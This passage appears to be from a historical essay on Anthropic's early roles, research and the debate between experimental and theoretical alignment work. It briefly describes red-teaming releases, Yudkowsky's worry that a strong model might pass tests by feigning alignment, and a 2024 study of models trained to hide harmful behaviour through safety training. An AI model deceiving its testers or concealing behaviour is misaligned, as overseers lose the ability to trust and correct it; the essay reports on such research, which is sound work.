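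The data covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and included scores from COMPAS, a risk-assessment program. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, correctly predicted whether people would reoffend 63 per cent of the time, close to the 66 per cent for COMPAS. It also showed a similar racial bias. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged Black people 1.92 times as often as white people. For the largest model, the ratio was 1.5 when the description omitted race and 2.21 when it included it. Askell gave feedback on the experiment.

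The result is better evidence for the point about unexpected abilities than for any conclusion about the courts. Ganguli and colleagues warned that the data had its own errors and biases. The model also wrongly flagged fewer people in both groups than COMPAS did, in absolute terms.

The policy proposals also drew on the technical work. Hernandez's figures showed that the computing power used in the largest experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold in about a decade, while universities' share of such experiments had fallen sharply. The paper proposed publicly subsidised computing for academics. It compared the $5 billion cost of the Large Hadron Collider with the $1 million to $10 million cost of training a model like GPT-3, which means the collider's budget would have paid for at least 500 such models.

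They also urged developers to "red team" their models for harmful behaviour and to publish the methods. Anthropic did so later that year in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), and released 38,961 attacks that people had made on its models. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other types showed no such trend. The paper's first three authors were Ganguli, a neuroscientist; Lovitt, a member of the policy group; and Kernion, a philosopher.

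Clark's policy group could have experiments run as well as comment on finished research, and Ganguli could run them himself. But the proposals came from a company with an interest in the rules, and several, such as voluntary standards and internal red teaming, would have left developers with considerable control.

### Operations, security and law

Daniela Amodei was responsible for operations from the start. Anthropic advertised for operations staff in May 2021, and some of the people named in the first paper's acknowledgements may have done operations work.

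Security was still a gap in March 2022, and Nova DasSarma covered it alongside running the cluster.

The early papers credit nobody with legal work. The company needed contracts and employment advice, but it could have bought both from an outside firm.

### Social scientists

In 2019, almost three years before the first paper, Askell and Geoffrey Irving called for social scientists to help study human judgment. None of the early authors has a published background in experimental psychology, economics or political science. Ganguli comes closest, since neuroscience was among the fields Irving and Askell listed, but his research was in theoretical neuroscience, machine learning and data analysis.

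Philosophers, policy staff and engineers did the work that a social scientist might have done. Askell trained the first workers, Olsson advised on recruiting and training them, and Kernion later managed them. The data they collected was useful, but the trouble with hurried workers in the first paper suggests that someone experienced in running human experiments would have helped.

The company knew it lacked this expertise. Its November 2021 appeal for engineers mentioned social science as a desirable extra, a much weaker request than OpenAI's 2019 announcement, which offered social scientists full-time research jobs.

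### Product and sales

The May 2021 announcement offered no jobs in product or sales. The company planned to spend the money on research and prototypes. The openings its staff described over the following ten months were also technical. Anthropic did not release Claude to customers until March 2023.

Researchers did think about commercial uses. For the February 2022 paper, Ganguli asked language models to predict how people would rate films. The typical error fell from 1.06 stars for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest, compared with 0.82 for the best specialised system. Extending the trend, Ganguli and colleagues estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system, about 15,000 times as many as Anthropic's largest. They concluded that nobody was likely to sell a film-rating service based on a language model for several years. They were forecasting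 the economics of large models, and Anthropic was not developing such a service.

### When each role appeared

A dash in the table means the company's staff did not ask for the role by name in the May 2021 announcement or in the interviews and appeals they used for recruiting up to March 2022.

| Role | First public request | First evidence on staff |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | — | January 2021 (Clark) |
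| Operations | May 2021 | January 2021 (Daniela Amodei) |
| Security | August 2021 | No specialist identified by March 2022 |
| Philosophy | — | By December 2021 (Askell, Kernion) |
| Societal impacts | — | By December 2021 (Ganguli) |
| Social science | November 2021, as an optional skill for engineers | None identified by April 2022 |
| Law | — | None identified by April 2022 |
| Product and sales | — | None identified by April 2022 |
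| Theoretical alignment work | — | None identified by April 2022 |

The company also posted vacancies on its website, and some could have been for other roles. The evidence from staff is stronger for research than for business, because theorists usually publish. A theorist on staff would probably have been listed as a paper's author or named in its contribution notes, while a lawyer or salesperson could easily be among the eight or so employees who were never authors.

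Some of the early research was highly mathematical, but it was not theoretical alignment work. Nelson Elhage and his colleagues used linear algebra to explain transformers and checked their explanations against small trained models. Olsson "contributed crucially to alignment ideas" for the first paper, but she also worked on interpretability and helped with the human tests. The company could discuss theory at length with outsiders such as Paul Christiano, whom Askell and colleagues thanked.

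### The first paper's case for experiments

Askell and colleagues wrote that many people wanted to align general-purpose AI but few had tried to do it directly. They thought most alignment research concerned very specialised systems, tested one technique on part of the problem, or was "rather speculative and theoretical".

They thought that anyone who could attack a problem directly needed a good excuse not to. Researchers used to have one, because there was no capable general-purpose AI to study. Large language models had removed that excuse, since a team could now try to make one helpful, honest and harmless, and see where it failed.

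They also gave practical reasons. People can ask a language model almost anything, so it can fail in ways a narrow test would miss. Researchers can compare several methods on the same model and drop the expensive ones that add little. Better behaviour would also reduce the harm existing models were doing, whatever happened with more powerful ones.

Under the plan, the researchers expected either to run into specific technical obstacles, which they would describe for other researchers, or to convince themselves that they had aligned the models then available. In the second case, they wanted outsiders to examine the results closely. They acknowledged that they might also fail in uninteresting ways because of their own limitations.

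This is a good argument for doing experiments, but a weaker one for relying on them alone. Earlier researchers had relied on theory because they lacked suitable models. When such models became available, that did not make the theories wrong, or show that current models had the faults those researchers were worried about.

### The theorists' reply

Some of the people most worried about alignment expected extremely capable systems to be different in kind from those of 2021. Askell and colleagues shared the concern but argued that the best place to start was still to make a current model behave well, then check whether the methods kept working as models grew. If everyone kept failing, the failures would show which problems were hardest and give people a persuasive reason to spend more on alignment and be more cautious about building larger models.

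Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the opposing case in his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He argued that many of the alignment problems of a superintelligent system would not appear naturally in systems too weak to be dangerous. For example, a weak model that passes a test has little ability to deceive its testers, but a much stronger one might pass because it realises that looking aligned would help it reach some other goal. Researchers normally learn from their mistakes, but Yudkowsky thought that the first serious mistake with such a system could kill everyone.

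Anthropic's own work partly supports this objection. Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities might be hard to anticipate and appear as suddenly as the ability to add three-digit numbers had. If so, good behaviour in a model with 52 billion parameters is only limited evidence that a much larger one will behave well.

The disagreement depends on whether dangerous behaviour appears in milder forms first. If it does, experiments on each generation of models can give researchers warning and let them improve their methods. If it appears suddenly, along with the ability to hide it, those experiments may only give them false confidence. No model available in 2021 or 2022 was capable enough to test this. Theory had a weakness too, because without experiments its practitioners had few ways to discover that they were wrong, as Dario Amodei had complained in 2017.

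Christiano's career shows that theoretical and experimental work could coexist. He led an experimental team at OpenAI before leaving to found a theoretical organisation. Anthropic could have hired a theorist in 2021 without giving up its experiments, but it is unclear whether it tried.

### When theorists joined

Evan Hubinger, who had worked on theoretical questions at MIRI, was at Anthropic by 2023. His best-known work there was experimental. In January 2024, he and his colleagues reported that language models they had trained to hide harmful behaviour could keep that behaviour through safety training. The experiment tested a worry that had come from theory, so his move brought theoretical and experimental research closer together.

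Anthropic later hired philosophers. Joe Carlsmith, who had written a long report in 2021 on whether AI systems that seek power could threaten humanity's survival, announced his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). Daily Nous reported that Ben Levinstein was there by March 2026, and in July that Harvey Lederman was joining "to work on alignment and character". Clark said in June that the company had just hired "a whole bunch" of philosophers (University of York, *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI*, 2026).

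Philosophers may still have been a larger share of the staff at the beginning than later. Askell and Kernion made up about 5 per cent of the roughly 40 people at Anthropic in April 2022. To match that share in late 2024, when it had almost a thousand employees, the company would have needed nearly 50 philosophers.
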